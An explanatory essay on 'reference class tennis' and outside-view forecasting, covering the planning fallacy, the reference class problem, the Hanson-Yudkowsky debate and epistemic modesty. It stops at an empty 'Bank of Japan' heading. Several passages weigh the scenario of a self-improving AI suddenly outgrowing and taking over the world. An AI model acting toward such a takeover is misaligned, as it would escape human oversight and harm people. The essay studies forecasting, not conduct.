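# Reference class tennis and the dispute over outside-view reasoning

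## What reference class tennis is and where the term came from

Reference class tennis is an argument in which each side predicts an event by comparing it with a different set of past cases, and neither side can show that its set is the right one. The name comes from LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. In the comments on *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, a 2009 LessWrong post by the pseudonymous blogger taw, a user called Bongo gave the example of meeting a bear, which is both a land mammal and a carnivorous predator. Bongo said that most land mammals are not dangerous but most carnivorous predators are. taw replied that the great majority of carnivorous predators are tiny insects and the like, which makes them a safer class than land mammals, and then suggested "animals bigger than me", which tend to be quite dangerous. Another user thought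 that smaller carnivores hurt more people, and a third brought up the hippopotamus, but no one added any facts about the bear.

### Inside view and outside view

A reference class is a set of past cases that someone judges similar to the one they want to predict, and the base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that class. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky pointed out that a person planning a task can use two kinds of information, the details of the task and how long similar tasks took. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) was an early paper to present this idea using the terms "inside view" and "outside view". A forecaster who takes the inside view works from the details and causes of the case at hand, while one who takes the outside view ignores those details and predicts from the statistics of similar past cases. Kahneman and Lovallo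 argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and anchor on their plans, which makes their forecasts too optimistic.

LessWrong's page *Inside/Outside View* gives an example. A person who can do 20% of a project in a day expects to finish in five days. If they instead consider that they finished every earlier project just before its deadline, and that this deadline is 30 days away, they expect to finish in 30 days. Reference class forecasting formalizes the second method. The forecaster chooses a reference class, takes its distribution of outcomes and places the new case in it. People on the forum later used "outside view" to mean much more than this, which led Daniel Kokotajlo to propose dropping the phrase.

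Kahneman's standard example was a failure of his own. *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, a LessWrong post, reproduces the 1993 paper's account of a team he worked with in 1976 to design a course on judgement and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, he asked each member to write down how long the work would take. In a 2023 interview quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, he recalled that all the answers fell between one and a half and two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable groups had fared. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed at least seven or eight years. He already knew this when he gave his own short estimate minutes before.

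The pessimistic forecast proved very accurate. In an article for McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman called that accuracy surely a fluke. His general argument was that the outside view shows roughly where the answer lies if the forecaster has chosen the reference class properly. The class was obvious for a new curriculum, but for a new film, he said in the interview, it might be the director's earlier films or other films of the genre. He advised trying several classes and trusting the result if they agree. If they disagree, he said, "you need to do some more thinking", but he did not specify what kind.

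### The planning-fallacy studies

Much of the outside view's good reputation comes from research on the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's own tasks to finish sooner than similar tasks did. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses and asked when they would hand them in. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. These averages leave out four students who had still not finished two semesters later, so they understate the group's delays. Fewer than a third of the students met their own best estimate. When asked to suppose that everything went as badly as it possibly could, the students predicted 48.6 days, and fewer than half finished even by then.

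Later studies in the same paper looked for the cause. When students thought aloud while predicting, they talked mostly about how the work ahead would go and little about how earlier work had gone. The optimism disappeared in a group told to connect relevant past experience with the prediction. People predicting someone else's finishing time guessed too late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (2002) write in *Inside the Planning Fallacy* that people's forecasts for their own tasks are rosier than even their own general beliefs about how long such tasks take.

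Two further results circulate on LessWrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded the forum, reports in his essay *Planning Fallacy* that Buehler and his colleagues asked one group of people to describe exactly when, where and how they would do their Christmas shopping. That group expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while a second group, which only gave a date, expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. The other result, the first example in LessWrong Wiki's *Outside view*, is that Japanese students expected to finish essays 10 days before the deadline and on average finished one day before.

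These findings are good evidence that detailed plans make people more optimistic, but weaker evidence for the outside view as a general method. The Christmas experiment compared more planning with less, and neither group received statistics about past shopping. The thesis students' predictions were far too early but correlated at 0.77 with the true dates, so their inside views were informative about who would finish before whom. Making the students pessimistic reduced the bias but not the typical size of the error, which stayed at about 23 days. In all of these tasks, the person had done something very similar before. Buehler and colleagues listed the difficulty of deciding which past experiences count as "similar" as one reason people fail to use them.

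### The reference class problem in philosophy

Philosophers have known this difficulty since the nineteenth century as the reference class problem. Any single case belongs to many classes, and the outcome may have a different frequency in each. In a well-known example, most of the people at a rodeo got in without paying. The share who failed to pay is 99% among all attendees, 10% among former boy scouts, and 33% among Canadians. The problem is to estimate how likely it is that Alfred, a Canadian former boy scout at the rodeo, failed to pay. Hans Reichenbach's 1949 rule was to use the narrowest class for which reliable data exist. But Alfred is the only Canadian former boy scout there, so that class provides no data about anyone else. The rule also can't choose between former boy scouts and Canadians, because neither class contains the other.

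In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) consider someone who has to make thousands of such predictions instead of one. In one of their examples, a hospital has two statistical models that each estimate every patient's probability of readmission. In every reference class anyone has thought to test, each model's average prediction matches the actual frequency to within a small margin, ε. Yet the two models' predictions differ by more than ε for a share of patients at least as large as ε.

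The hospital can use the disagreement to correct the models. It splits the patients on whom the models differ into those whom the first model rates higher and those whom it rates lower. At least one of these groups must contain ε/2 or more of all patients. In that group, the models' average predictions are more than ε apart, so the actual frequency, whatever it is, must be more than ε/2 from at least one of them. The group is therefore a new reference class on which the data show that at least one model is wrong. The hospital corrects that model, which lowers its squared error by on the order of ε³, and repeats the process. Squared error cannot fall below zero, so the process stops after on the order of 1/ε³ rounds, and by then the models rarely differ by much. With ε at 0.05, 95% confidence and a starting error of at most 0.1, Roth and Tolbert estimate that this would take about 800 rounds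 and 34,000 patient records.

None of this helps with Alfred, as they acknowledge. The procedure needs many recorded outcomes from the same population, and a single individual can still have two different probabilities that are equally well supported. The arguments about reference classes on LessWrong were mostly about events that would happen once or not at all.

### The 2009 post and the first "tennis" comment

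taw published the post on contrarianism on 25 November 2009. It began from a remark by the economist Robin Hanson that mainstream scientists are usually right and contrarians usually wrong. If that is so, an outsider can skip the details of a scientific dispute and ask only which side is mainstream. taw tried this on climate science and got three answers. As "mainstream science" it deserves great credence, and one can dismiss the doubters. As "highly politicized science", a class in which taw put macroeconomics and work on nuclear winter, it becomes orders of magnitude more likely to be completely wrong. As one more scientific prediction of doom, after overpopulation and peak oil, it is almost certainly wrong, because in taw's view no such prediction had ever come true.

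taw's own habit was to use the second class for the effect on the climate and the third for the effect on human welfare, but the post offered no rule for choosing. The choice seemed to taw as subjective as a Bayesian prior, the degree of belief a person starts from before seeing evidence, with the added trouble that the evidence needed to bring the two sides together would never arrive. The problem went away only where people could agree on the class beforehand, as they can when forecasting the cost of public works.

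Several commenters disputed the base rates themselves. One asked when the scientific literature, as opposed to the newspapers, had ever agreed that catastrophic overpopulation was certain. Stuart Armstrong called the list of politicized sciences one-sided and suggested adding evolution and the dispute over vaccines and autism, both fields where the mainstream has held up well. So two people can agree on a class and still get different rates, depending on which examples they include. taw's rates were impressions based on a handful of examples, not a count. Hanson responded by proposing to collect a long list of historical disputes, code each one for features such as these, and see which rules of thumb would have picked the winners.

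Others suggested ways to combine the classes. One way was to use their intersection, which is a smaller and more relevant class. This is Reichenbach's rule again, and it runs into Alfred's difficulty because few sciences are at once mainstream, politicized and used to predict disaster. Another way was to start from a prior and adjust it for each class, discounting for overlap. That is sound in principle, but no one had the figures it requires on the strength and overlap of each class.

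The earliest known use of the phrase is in Yudkowsky's comment on this post. He observed that arguments among people who aim to be rational turn into "a game of reference class tennis" surprisingly often. He guessed that this happens because people's beliefs come partly from intuitions they cannot inspect, and when they try to pass an intuition on, they point to cases they see as similar. His own rule was to stop comparing cases and examine the causes at work inside the thing itself.

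The user CronoDAS replied that this is often impractical. For example, a sixteen-year-old in a classroom cannot check how many protons a gold atom has, so she must judge the credibility of whoever is telling her. Yudkowsky agreed that people should then work out whose reports of experiments to trust, and start from there. taw held that even a fairly bad reference class beats the best inside view people can realistically produce, because they are so poor at inside-view analysis. When Yudkowsky defended a more modest kind of causal reasoning, taw asked whether there was any evidence that it did better than chance, and Hanson again asked for data.

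### Cryonics, the singularity and "PONG"

In a later post, taw asked whether some questions have no usable reference class, and chose examples that the forum cared about. taw grouped cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them, with everything else that has promised eternal life. taw grouped the singularity, a sudden transformation of the world by superhuman AI, with beliefs in the coming of a new world, a huge class with a "consistent 0% success rate". taw therefore assigned both a very low probability, and invited readers to find a convincing class in which cryonics or the singularity would do well.

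Readers proposed many other reference classes. They suggested that cryonics could be grouped with heart transplants and resuscitation, which brought people back from what had once counted as irreversible death, or with flying machines and other things that people had said science would never do. Several commenters pointed out that the Industrial Revolution had produced a new world. Yudkowsky replied with a parody, in which he assigned taw's scepticism to the class "beliefs the future will be just like the past", gave that class a success rate of zero as well, and wrote "PONG", adding that it was taw's move. He then said that he did not believe in the game, and that past cases are a sound guide when they differ from the new one no more than they differ from each other. This test is also relevant to his dispute with Hanson over forecasting AI from past economic growth.

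One commenter suggested that reference classes work because cases that share visible features tend to share hidden ones too, and the hidden ones determine what happens. Cryonics belongs with religion and the alchemists' elixir if it is classified by its promise of a very long life, but with surgery if classified by whether a scientific theory supports it. If the commenter is right, choosing between these classes means deciding which hidden features matter, which requires some view of how cryonics works. The outside view would then depend on the inside view in the cases people most want to argue about. However, the commenter also thought that simple boundaries leave a forecaster less room for self-deception.

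### Yudkowsky's definition and the objection to it

Yudkowsky defined the term in 2012, in a LessWrong thread about "Tool AI". Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had suggested that advanced AI might resemble Google Maps, which gives its user advice and does not drive the car. Yudkowsky remarked that he could talk productively with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who also looked more kindly than he did on AI that only answers questions, because the two of them worked through particular proposals and did not play reference class tennis. Pressed on the phrase, he gave it three distinguishing marks:

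- There are many possible reference classes, and everyone in the argument has a different favourite.
- The new case is obviously less like the members of the class than those members are like each other, if they form a natural group at all and nobody picked them afterwards to suit the conclusion.
- The person citing the class does so in a way that tries to shut down further argument, for instance by saying that it always happens like that.

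His early example was Socrates' argument in Plato's *Phaedo*. Socrates observes that opposites come from each other, as the greater comes from the less and waking comes from sleep. He infers that the living come from the dead, so souls must exist in the underworld.

One commenter objected that the second and third marks in Yudkowsky's definition make bad reasoning part of what the phrase means, so that anyone who uses similar cases well is not playing reference class tennis. Karnofsky had taken the phrase as a neutral name for a method, and had replied that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how best to use the method and how useful it was. That reply made no sense under Yudkowsky's definition. The commenter had been fond of the phrase but now planned to use it less. Another user was surprised that anyone had thought it was not a slur on the other side's argument, but granted that such slurs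 are sometimes deserved.

Another complaint was that Yudkowsky was playing reference class tennis too, because setting aside all similar past cases and settling a question by its details also puts it in a class of one's own choosing. On this view, he was trying to win the game while denying that he was playing. Yudkowsky answered, "And atheism is a religion, and bald is a hair color." That is a fair reply to the charge of playing, but it doesn't answer the question taw and Hanson had raised in 2009 about how often reasoning from the details has turned out right on matters of this kind.

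Yudkowsky answered the charge that the definition was loaded by asking which of the three marks was missing in Karnofsky's case. He thought the first was obviously present, since other people had other favourite classes for advanced AI. On the second, he argued that such an AI would differ from Google Maps and Yelp far more than those two differ from each other, and that a great deal of software gives no advice at all, but he conceded that this mark was "a legitimate point of dispute". He saw only small and forgivable traces of the third, fewer than in his debate with Hanson. The second mark is a judgement of similarity, and disagreement about similarity is what starts the two sides trading classes. Someone who wants to show that an opponent is playing reference class tennis in Yudkowsky's sense therefore has to win that disagreement first. Establishing the first mark doesn't require settling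 it, and two people can meet that mark in good faith.

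## Can past cases predict an unprecedented event?

The debate with Hanson that Yudkowsky recalled in 2012 took place mainly in blog posts from late 2008, which appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). It was about the intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability that would happen if AI began to improve AI. Both men thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that its impact would be almost unprecedented. They disagreed about whether anyone could use past events to predict how it would go.

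### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's reference class was a short list of occasions when growth suddenly became much faster. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), he fitted curves to estimates of world economic output over the past two million years. He found long periods of steady exponential growth, which he called modes, each with its own doubling time. He added the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, but noted that brain size isn't directly comparable with output. The table uses the doubling times that Yudkowsky later quoted from Hanson. Its last column applies each past speed-up to today's economy, which doubles about every 15 years.

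| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Next doubling time if the speed-up recurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – | – |
| Human hunters | 230,000 years | about 150 times | about 37 days |
| Farming | 860 years | about 270 times | about 20 days |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 57 times | about 96 days |

Simple division therefore gives a next doubling time of roughly three weeks to three months, but Yudkowsky reported Hanson's forecast as one to two weeks. The figures differ because they are based on two different fits that Hanson made to the data.

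In the first fit, Hanson added several exponential curves together. To match the slow start of the Industrial Revolution, he needed an extra growth mode with a doubling time of 58 years, which he found hard to interpret. If that counts as a separate mode, two of the past speed-ups were quite small, and the next doubling time could be as long as four years.

Hanson preferred the second fit, which allows either sudden or gradual transitions between modes. Total output is (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a), where x is output from the old mode and y is output from the new one. When a is 1, this is ordinary addition. A very large a makes the transition almost instant, and a value close to zero makes it very slow. The best-fitting value of a was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, but only 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. In this fit, the industrial transition is still under way, and the economy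 is heading for a doubling time of 6.3 years. The three past speed-ups were by factors of about 150, 250 and 140. Dividing 6.3 years by these factors gives doubling times of 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

The two fits match the historical record almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%, so the data give little basis for choosing between two weeks and four years. Hanson's published ranges also changed. In a June 1998 message, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he gave one month to four years. In a 2004 essay that Hal Finney (2004) reposted to a mailing list, he gave seven to sixteen days. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he wrote that a speed-up of 60 to 250 times would bring a doubling time of a week to a month. This range is about right if the economy is heading for a six-year doubling time, but not for the 15 years he mentions in the same passage. In the abstract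 of a later version of the 1998 paper, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

Hanson tested the method on the past by using only data up to 1900. The first fit predicted that world output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the actual growth was 37-fold. His preferred fit predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the full arrival of industry around 2060 instead of 2020. But it gave nearly the same industrial doubling time as the full data, 6.4 years against 6.3. Hanson concluded that the method is better at estimating growth rates than dates, and his dates for the next transition vary accordingly. If the industrial era lasts for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next growth mode is already overdue. If it lasts for as many as brain growth did, the next mode will arrive around 2075.

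He included only changes that raised the overall growth rate enough to start a new mode, which excludes fire, writing, cities, printing and electricity. He also proposed a possible cause for the next mode, a cheaper substitute for human labour. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so such a substitute would affect the whole economy. Factories could make machine workers much faster than people can raise and educate children, and the cost of computing was already falling faster than the economy grew. He thought the most likely route was to scan human brains and run copies of them on computers.

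In a 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson warned against pleading that this time is different. He wrote that people keep relying too much on the inside view even after hearing that the outside view works better, partly because detailed reasoning shows off what they know. They then look for reasons to treat the current case as an exception, as they did when they said the old rules didn't apply to the dotcom economy. He expected to hear the same argument about the next transition and recommended "a wary open mind". The planning-fallacy studies give this warning some support, since the students who missed their own deadlines also had plans for doing better.

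One commenter pointed out that Hanson's own growth forecast, an economy doubling every week or two, would already be an explosion. The larger disagreement was over whether a single AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Here too he used past cases. The first form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, but the pioneers of farming and industry gained a much smaller advantage, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking to competitors.

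Hanson also cited Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who planned to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed without gaining a dominant position. Hanson argued that this happened because most tools need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community. Yudkowsky called the comparison "flabbergasting". He thought the important variable was how quickly a system's output feeds back into its own ability, and that this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not.

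### Drawing from the same barrel

Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for forecasts about homework and Christmas shopping. In an early mailing-list message, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, he limited the term to cases where a forecaster can look up what happened the last dozen times someone tried much the same thing. He did not count picking analogies to support a thesis, even when they were presented in statistical language.

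Yudkowsky set out the test most fully in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010). Suppose a researcher has well over a hundred records of students who planned to finish about nine days before a deadline and finished one or two days before it. A new student plans to finish eight days early and has missed similar targets three times. Predicting that this student will finish one day early is like predicting the next ball from a barrel that has produced many similar ones. The cases meet the test of similarity Yudkowsky had given taw, and roughly the same forces act in all of them. The researcher can reasonably stop listening to the student's reasons for optimism.

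Hanson's growth modes do not pass this test. There are only four, they range from animal brains to factories, and an AI that redesigns itself would differ from all of them. Yudkowsky still found the extrapolation interesting. He mainly objected to treating it as the best available estimate and distrusting any argument about how such an AI would work. The evidence for doing so came from everyday tasks such as homework and shopping, and he didn't see how it applied to self-redesigning AI.

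He had made a similar argument in *The Outside View's Domain* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a dialogue in which Plato defends the inference from sleeping and waking to life after death. Phaecrinon, an invented sceptic, asks why life shouldn't be like a candle, which burns out and does not relight. He also points out that engineers can calculate how a new bridge will behave before it is built, and that they landed a spacecraft on the Moon without a previous landing to learn from. Plato replies that engineers have earned trust in their calculations through a long record of success, and that people without such a record should rely on past cases. He adds that if people may argue about reference classes, every software manager will claim that their project belongs with those that finished on time.

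Phaecrinon concedes that reasoning about a poorly understood process is very uncertain, but he thinks it gives people who disagree about the mechanism a common subject to argue about and perhaps test. People who start from different "self-evident" reference classes have no way to resolve their disagreement. Yudkowsky gives Plato the last word, and nothing in the dialogue refutes Plato's reply that an easier argument isn't necessarily a more accurate one, and that either of two conflicting outside views might still be more reliable than the best inside view.

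Hanson took the dialogue as an attack on his growth forecast and replied in *Parsing The Parable* (Hanson, 2008). He wrote that he had not called his outside view the only one or the best one, and that he thought inside and outside views were usually about equally valuable. He agreed that people disagree more about which cases to include when a subject is very uncertain. But he argued that uncertainty also makes it harder for someone reasoning from causes to choose which factors to include and what values to give them. He saw no general rule that greater uncertainty favors the inside view.

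### The weak inside view

In a post from the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky divided forecasting problems into three kinds. When people understand each part precisely, as with a moon rocket or a computer chip, they can calculate a result that no one has seen before. When a task resembles many earlier ones and people tend to be optimistic about it, they should use the statistics of those earlier tasks. When something is new and the underlying causes have changed, neither method works well, and the best available option is what he called the weak inside view. Forecasters using it picture the causal process and draw only rough conclusions, and only where the arguments strongly favour one side.

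His example was Moore's Law, the observation that computing power doubles about every two years. In 2008 he would not have bet against someone who extended the trend to 2015. He objected to extending it past the arrival of superhuman AI, because human engineers produced the trend and its pace depends partly on how fast they think. If minds running a million times faster took over the work, progress ought to speed up, regardless of the earlier trend. He would not say by how much, or whether growth would remain exponential, since it might instead shoot up to the limits of physics and stop.

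This is a convincing objection to extending Moore's Law, but it applies less directly to Hanson's argument. The causes of growth changed at every step in his series, yet he claimed that the jumps were similar in size. Yudkowsky could answer that human brains did the thinking in the hunting, farming and industrial eras, so only the first jump involved a new kind of mind. Yudkowsky did ask why the jumps had been similar and whether the same reasons still held. Hanson suggested that each mode starts once the previous one reaches a certain scale, but this explains the timing of a jump better than its size.

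Yudkowsky then asked how surprised Hanson would be if the pattern failed to continue. Hanson put the probability of that at between a quarter and a half, which he described as one or two bits of surprise. (An event with a probability of a half carries one bit, and one with a probability of a quarter carries two.) He then asked what analysis led Yudkowsky to believe that a single machine might suddenly take over.

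### Which abstractions to trust

Hanson rejected the choice between surface analogy and causal reasoning. He argued that everyone uses abstractions, which keep some details and ignore others, and that whether an abstraction is good depends on its purpose. For example, noting that a hammer and a mask have similar texture and colours helps when choosing something to hang on a wall, but is useless for working out how hard the hammer is to carry. For machine intelligence, he relied on ideas about economic growth that thousands of researchers had tested on other cases over decades. Yudkowsky was using concepts he had largely worked out himself, and Hanson thought Yudkowsky had to show that they worked.

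Yudkowsky replied that an abstraction needs a basis. Someone can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates from earlier hemlock deaths, or from knowing that the poison disrupts the junction between nerve and muscle. The second method requires knowledge of how such molecules behave, but no earlier hemlock deaths. He thought that using one word, "singularity", for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI nearly assumed the conclusion, and that deciding they belong together already takes causal reasoning. Hanson's choice of growth rates and Yudkowsky's choice of self-improvement both rest on a view about what matters, but Hanson's concepts had at least been used on other problems.

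In the 2010 post, Yudkowsky offered a rival class consisting of the origin of life and the change from evolution to human design. He concluded from it that anyone who expects things to continue roughly as before will turn out far too conservative. He didn't present this as a better forecast. He argued that the right class would become obvious only once the outcome was known, too late to help predict it. If one AI rapidly outgrew the rest of the world, people would say it had been like the origin of life; if the whole economy accelerated, like the invention of agriculture; and if nothing happened, like the failed prophecies in taw's class.

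Hanson objected in the comments to the suggestion that he had tried to end the argument. He wrote that he had spent far more time than most people on Yudkowsky's case, and that his criticisms mainly concerned whether its abstractions were well grounded. He also described inside and outside views as the ends of a continuum, with outside views using features whose value is widely known and inside views using more internal features and longer chains of inference.

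Yudkowsky accepted that Hanson didn't usually try to halt debate but maintained that the 2008 warning had done so, because it implied that arguing further was a sign of pride. He asked what anyone was supposed to do once Hanson had said that his own abstractions were closer to the surface. He suggested listing the underlying events as bare facts, without labels such as "growth mode", and seeing how much they imply about AI. He thought that the facts about agriculture would imply very little. Hanson answered that they should openly discuss every abstraction, including "intelligence" and "self-improving", and consider what each leaves out and how well it has served other people.

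Another commenter defended Hanson, arguing that predicting certain evidence will be weak is different from trying to stop an argument. In the commenter's view, Hanson was entitled to say which arguments were unlikely to move him, and he had kept replying to the others. Hanson added that he had meant to warn against relying too much on the inside view, not against exploring it. Yudkowsky thought this was little better, since people could then discuss his arguments but would lose respect if they acted on them. The charge that Hanson was trying to stop the argument fits the wording of his warning better than his conduct over two years of debate.

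The same thread showed that an agreed set of cases may not settle a forecast either. Hanson said the obvious outside view of meeting aliens was the record of earlier contacts. Yudkowsky asked why one shouldn't draw a trend line through that record, with contacts becoming more peaceful as technology advances, and conclude that aliens would be extremely peaceful.

### How strong is either method?

Four growth modes provide only three speed-ups, one of which involves brains rather than an economy. That is very little evidence for a forecast accurate to within a week, and the choice of curve changes the answer from weeks to years. One critic compared the forecast to predicting the next Miss World's shoe size from the sizes of the last four winners. The forecast is better than that, since economic growth has causes that might recur. It gives a reason to doubt that growth rates must stay where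 they have been for the past century, though the precise doubling time deserves much less confidence.

Yudkowsky's method has a different weakness. He admitted that he could hardly think of a past case in which such causal reasoning had conflicted with a trend, so he couldn't check how well it had done. Engineers can trust their calculations because they have tested the parts elsewhere, but no one had done this for a self-improving AI. Rough predictions are also hard to score. When a commenter pressed him on the word "eventually", he said his probability for an intelligence explosion peaked 20 to 40 years ahead, or roughly 2030 to 2050, with a long tail after that.

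There is some evidence that simple statistics can beat expert judgment on questions other than homework and shopping. A commenter cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that simple models generally beat experts at forecasting political events, and that experts committed to one big theory did especially badly. Yudkowsky had not read Tetlock's book and suspected that someone had built the models after the fact. Even if Tetlock is right, he studied large numbers of forecasts that could be scored, and no such record exists for the arrival of superhuman AI.

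One commenter proposed, as Hanson had in 2009, collecting past disputes and counting which side had been right. Yudkowsky expected the outside view to lose its advantage as cases became less alike, but he thought either side could rig the count. Supporters of the outside view could choose a reference class after learning the answer, or treat every failed prophet as a typical inside-view forecaster. Their opponents could pick the one person who happened to be right, or use only famous breaks with the past. He wanted both sides to state in advance what they expected to find. Doing so would make the test fairer, but it wouldn't settle whether AI resembled the disputes in the sample.

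### The record as of December 2026

AI has progressed fast so far, but there is little sign of a new growth mode. The AI evaluation organization METR tracks the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined as the time people typically take for tasks that an AI completes with 50% success. They found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%. That figure measures construction rather than AI's effect on productivity. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites an adjusted measure of US productivity that grew only 0.07%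 in the year to early 2026. This evidence neither refutes nor confirms Hanson's view. His range of dates runs to about 2075, and he expected a new mode to exist on a small scale well before it affected total growth, but he also noted that sectors growing much faster than the economy almost always slow down. The shorter doubling time fits Yudkowsky's rough prediction that progress would speed up, but it also fits heavier spending on computing power, and METR (2026) cautions that time horizons don't convert directly into faster research. No single AI has suddenly left the rest of the world behind, and the years Yudkowsky thought most likely for that have not yet begun.

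## How far to defer to other people's judgement

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about which past events resemble the arrival of AI. People can also apply the outside view to their own beliefs. Someone can ask how often people who believed similar things on similar grounds turned out to be right. If most of that reference class were wrong, that person probably is too. In his short book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky attacked heavy reliance on this argument. He called such reliance modest epistemology, the view that people should put little weight on their own reasoning when others disagree or the case is novel.

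### The time-share buyer and the creationist

In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander described his father's visits to sales presentations for time-shares (shares in a holiday home). His father left every one convinced he should buy. The family reminded him that everyone who bought a time-share regretted it, and he answered that the salespeople had explained why theirs had no hidden problems. Eventually he accepted that he was a typical member of the class "people impressed with time-share presentations", nearly all of whom are wrong. He turned the offer down, though he still found it convincing.

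The method works for sales pitches because a skilled salesperson can convince people whether or not the offer is good, so feeling convinced is hardly evidence that it is. It also works because the same cause affects everyone in the reference class, as in Yudkowsky's barrel of similar balls.

Alexander then tried the method on evolution. About half of Americans believe in creation, so whichever side is right, about half of the people with an opinion are wrong. A believer in evolution should apparently put the chance of being right at 50%. The believer could reply that the evolution side includes the best biologists, but a creationist could reply that the creation side includes the most pious people and those who know Genesis best. Both then belong to the class of people who think their own side is better qualified to judge, and about half of that class is also wrong.

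Alexander thought it is sometimes right to reject this argument, but people who are badly wrong can reject it too. He imagined two psychiatric patients who each believe they are Jesus. One has heard it from the archangel Gabriel, the other has seen the Holy Spirit descend as a dove, and each explains why only his own evidence counts. Their defence has the same form as the one that cites the biologists. The difference is that studying living things does make people better judges of where species came from, and counting the people on each side can't establish that.

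### Lewis's case for modesty

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) defends a much stronger position than most people who use such arguments do. An epistemic peer is someone as well informed and as good at reasoning about a question as oneself. Lewis argues that in virtually all cases, the credences (degrees of belief expressed as probabilities) of one's peers and superiors should dominate one's own, and that one's own conviction should count for no more than any other single peer's. In practice, this means finding the experts on a question and adopting their answer if they agree, or having little confidence in any answer if they disagree.

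Lewis's main argument concerns two peers, Adam and Beatrice, who disagree about whether a tree is an oak. They have told each other everything they know, and Adam's credence is still 0.8 while Beatrice's is 0.4. Oliver, an outsider, knows nothing about the tree except their credences, but he knows that they are equally good judges. He has no reason to favour either, so he should settle on 0.6. Lewis argued that Adam and Beatrice should do the same, because the right credence can't depend on which brain a person happens to have.

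One way to check Oliver's choice is to score each credence by its squared distance from the truth, counting an oak as 1 and any other tree as 0. Lower scores are better.

| Credence | Score if the tree is an oak | Score if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Beatrice, 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Average of Adam's and Beatrice's scores | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Midpoint, 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

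Whether or not the tree is an oak, the midpoint scores 0.04 better than Oliver would average by picking one of the two estimates at random. But it never beats the better estimate, which is Adam's if the tree is an oak and Beatrice's if it isn't. So the argument works only if nobody can tell who is more likely to be right. If there were good evidence that Adam knew more about oaks, he and Beatrice would not be peers, and Lewis would want both of them to end up closer to 0.8.

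Adam might want to average his estimate with Beatrice's and then move back towards his own, since he knows his own reasons in detail. Lewis replied that Adam's 0.8 already reflects those reasons. If Adam averages the joint figure of 0.6 with his 0.8 to get 0.7, he has given his own opinion three times the weight of Beatrice's.

Larger groups do better still if people's errors are independent and centred on the truth. The typical error of their average then shrinks with the square root of their number, so the average of 100 guesses has about a tenth of the error of a single guess. Lewis compared an amateur's brain to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock. Once amateurs know the expert's judgement, their own adds almost no information.

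Lewis was unpersuaded by the usual reasons for making an exception. He cited a poll in which 38 economists were fairly evenly divided on whether the minimum wage would reduce employment among low-skilled workers. All of them presumably know the argument against it that students who have taken one economics class may think is decisive. To people who say that ideology distorts economics, Lewis replied that amateurs have ideologies too and know less about the subject.

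### Two credences for one question

If everyone follows Lewis's advice, their opinions stop being independent. Suppose Beatrice moves from 0.4 to 0.6 while Adam stays at 0.8. Charlie, a third peer whose own impression is 0.4, averages the three figures and gets 0.6. This is too high, since the average of the three original impressions is about 0.53. Adam's opinion already has half the weight in Beatrice's new credence, so Charlie has counted it one and a half times.

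Lewis's solution is to keep two credences. One, "by my lights", reflects only one's own view of the evidence, while the other, "all things considered", also takes account of what others think. Beatrice can say the probability of an oak is 0.4 by her lights but 0.6 all things considered. Lewis recommended publishing the first figure, which other people can combine with their own, and usually keeping the second to oneself.

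This also answers the complaint that modest people would never discover anything. A researcher can accept that a theory the experts reject is probably wrong and still spend years developing it. Lewis quoted the economist Scott Sumner, who wrote that economists like him should develop their own models independently of the consensus but implement the consensus policy if they became dictator. Sumner saw no objective reason to prefer his own view to that of Paul Krugman, a rival economist. Lewis admitted that most people may be unable to work this way, and that groundbreaking researchers may generally have to be overconfident.

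### The Bank of Japan

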